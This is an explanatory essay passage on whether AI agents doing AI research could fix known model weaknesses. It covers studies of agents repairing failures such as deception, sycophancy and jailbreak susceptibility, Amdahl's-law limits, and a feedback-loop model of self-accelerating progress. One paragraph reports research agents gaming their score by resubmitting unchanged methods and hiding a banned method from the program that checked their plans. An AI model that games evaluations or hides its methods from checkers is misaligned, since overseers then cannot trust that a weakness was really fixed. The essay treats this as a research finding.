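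Even if the result holds for newer models, AI development may not need many original papers. Anthropic argues that most progress consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, a better test of the argument is whether AI can fix a known weakness in an AI model.

### Repairing a weakness that has a score

Researchers at Anthropic and the University of California, Berkeley, ran such a test in August 2026 (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*). They chose ten behavioral failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix each failure in a small open model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the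 model for about 30 minutes on one processor and received a score. The agents shared their results and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

Each failure had between three and five benchmarks. The score on a benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{new score}-\text{old score}}{\text{perfect score}-\text{old score}}$$

Going from 60 to 70 out of 100, for example, is a quarter of the possible improvement. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent gained nothing by improving only the easiest benchmarks. With three benchmarks, shares of 90%, 90% and 0% give a mean of zero, while three shares of 20% give 20%.

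The agents reduced all ten failures. Their top methods also beat the untrained model on ten benchmarks that the agents hadn't seen, one for each failure, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety also had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

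However, the agents reduced the failures without removing them. In two runs on sycophancy, the full system achieved 23% and 29% of the possible improvement.

A second experiment came closer to AI repairing its own successor. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, before most of that model's training in good conduct. After about 60 hours, the repaired version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model, which had Anthropic's full training. This is good evidence that a weaker model can do much of this kind of repair on a stronger one. However, Anthropic was studying its own models, and the audit covered only failures that the researchers had already listed.

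### When there is nothing to score

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that without a benchmark their agents have nothing to improve. Some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or because they were too minor in earlier models for anyone to measure. When the agents worked with a single benchmark for a failure, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. So before this method can repair a weakness, someone has to notice it and find several different ways to measure it.

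The tests must also be quick. A team of five agents can make 150 attempts in two days if each takes an hour or so. If a failure shows up only after a week of work, the same team would need 30 weeks to make 150 attempts. More teams would shorten the wait, but each would need its own computing power.

Kirgis and colleagues tried to repair a weakness that had no such score. After their early trials, they gave Claude Fable 5 the full logs and asked it to rewrite the harness so that the research agents would stop making the same mistakes. The model made sweeping changes based on a single run, and none seemed to address the main problems. Anthropic's limits on the model may have contributed, but the result still contrasts with the ten conduct failures, where the agents found out within the hour whether an idea had worked.

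An agent that works towards a score may also look for ways to raise it without fixing anything. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score, and some tried to hide a banned method from the program that checked their plans. None of the study's reported successes came from cheating. Chen and colleagues warn that a researcher more intent on high scores could tamper with the tests, and a weakness might then appear fixed when it isn't.

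Automation greatly strengthens the third premise, that someone will direct research at the weaknesses. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running an agent at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid people. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, plus the cost of the processors. Many weaknesses are too obscure to justify a month of an expert's time but could easily justify $960. Cheap research could therefore reach weaknesses that developers have neglected, as long as someone can write the tests.

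### The slowest step

Faster research may still be held up by the parts that AI can't accelerate. Suppose that a project takes one year, and AI does a share f of the work k times faster. That share now takes f/k years and the rest still takes 1 − f, so the whole project speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/k}$$

This formula comes from computing, where it is known as Amdahl's law.

| Share of work that AI speeds up (f) | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | No time at all |
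|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If AI speeds up 90% of the work, the project can go at most ten times faster, because the remaining 10% takes as long as before.

Anthropic has run into this limit. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude now produces code so quickly that human review has become the constraint. The company says its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it thinks this overstates the productivity gain. If writing code used to take half of an engineer's time and is now eight times faster, the work as a whole is only 1.8 times faster.

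Gusev and Bernal Neira had the same experience with their own research agents, and they expect that reviewing the output would take them months. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists, in which 46% of those who saved time by using AI spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its work.

But AI can raise this limit by taking over some of the reviewing. Raising f from 90% to 99% raises the maximum speed-up from 10 times to 100 times. Anthropic estimates that an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. Researchers can also change how they work, for example by running a thousand cheap experiments instead of carefully choosing ten.

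The formula also applies to each weakness separately, and f can vary a lot between them. Suppose that people would need a year to fix either of two weaknesses, and that AI does its share of the work 100 times faster. For a weakness in mathematics, AI might be able to do 99% of the work, so the fix would take about a week. For a weakness in managing suppliers, half of the year might be spent waiting to see how real suppliers respond, so the fix would still take about six months. Automated research would speed up both fixes, but they would come almost six months apart instead of together. AI research could therefore make capability profiles less even for a while.

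### Could the process accelerate by itself?

A proponent might answer that all these estimates take the researcher's ability as fixed. Better models do better research, which produces better models, and so on. Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether this feedback loop is strong enough to speed up AI progress without any growth in staff or computing power. They multiply three quantities:

$$r \times e \times c > 1$$

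Here r is the percentage by which algorithms become more efficient when research effort grows by 1%, e is the proportional increase in research effort for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and c is the number of points gained when efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.7. Progress accelerates if the product of r, e and c is above 1, but if it is below 1, progress slows down unless developers keep adding people and computers.

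Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Epoch AI's data give a c of about 6.5. The loop therefore sustains itself only if e is above 1/6.5, so that each extra point on the index adds more than about 15% to research effort.

They estimate e from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said they got about four times as much done with Claude Mythos Preview. They compare this gain with the index's 16-point rise since February 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was still unclear. Fourfold growth over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the loop has a little over half the strength it needs. They think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would make the loop even weaker.

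This conclusion is sensitive to its assumptions. The first row of the table is their estimate, and each of the other rows gives the result of the same formula with one assumption changed.

| Assumption | Needed per point | Estimated per point |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 15% | 9% |
| Staff get twice as much done, not four times | 15% | 4% |
| The whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 of the 16 points | 15% | 17% |
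| Algorithms become 10 times as efficient each year, not 3 | 7% | 9% |

The twofold figure is the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, and the tenfold figure is the highest of the yearly estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list. The loop is above its threshold in two of the four rows. Cunningham and colleagues also say that e has probably been rising. The estimate is therefore weak evidence that AI progress isn't yet accelerating by itself, and very weak evidence about next year.

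Cunningham and colleagues' distinction between narrow and broad capabilities matters more for the remaining weaknesses. Narrow capabilities help to improve algorithms, while broad ones are useful in the rest of the economy. The condition for acceleration includes only narrow capabilities, so AI could keep getting better at making AI training efficient while its bookkeeping improves no faster than before. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, and that it would favour software, mathematics and other tasks whose results are easy to check.

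Progress could also spread from narrow capabilities to broad ones. A system built to raise benchmark scores might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, or how to keep learning after its release. Either discovery would help with nearly every weakness that persists for lack of data or practice. This is probably the best reason to expect automated research to make AI's capabilities less uneven. But finding a new way to learn takes the kind of judgement that the agents in the two case studies lacked.

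### Which weaknesses would it remove?

The argument works best for weaknesses that people have already identified, can measure in several ways and can test quickly in software. The ten conduct failures fit this description. So do many of the mistakes agents make in simulated offices, such as forgetting a constraint or skipping the final check, although long tasks make each attempt slower and more expensive.

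Storing new memories is a harder case. Testing whether a model remembers something is simple, so automated researchers would have a score to improve. But if Khoja and Hiscott are right that storing memories needs a breakthrough, many small improvements to existing methods may not produce one.

Resistance to attack is harder still. The agents made models more resistant to known kinds of jailbreak, and the improvement carried over to a test they hadn't seen. In Go, however, defences that stopped familiar attacks failed once a new attacker could practise against the improved program. Attackers would also have access to AI that is better at research.

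Some weaknesses persist because AI lacks physical practice or access to an organisation's unwritten knowledge. AI that does AI research can design better robots and better ways to learn, but it can't supply the missing experience, and collecting that may take most of the time needed to overcome these weaknesses.

Poor judgement may be the hardest weakness for an AI researcher to remove, because it would also affect the research. A system that can't tell a good business plan from a bad one can't reliably tell whether training has improved its judgement of business plans. It would need human experts to grade the plans, or companies to try them and wait for the results.
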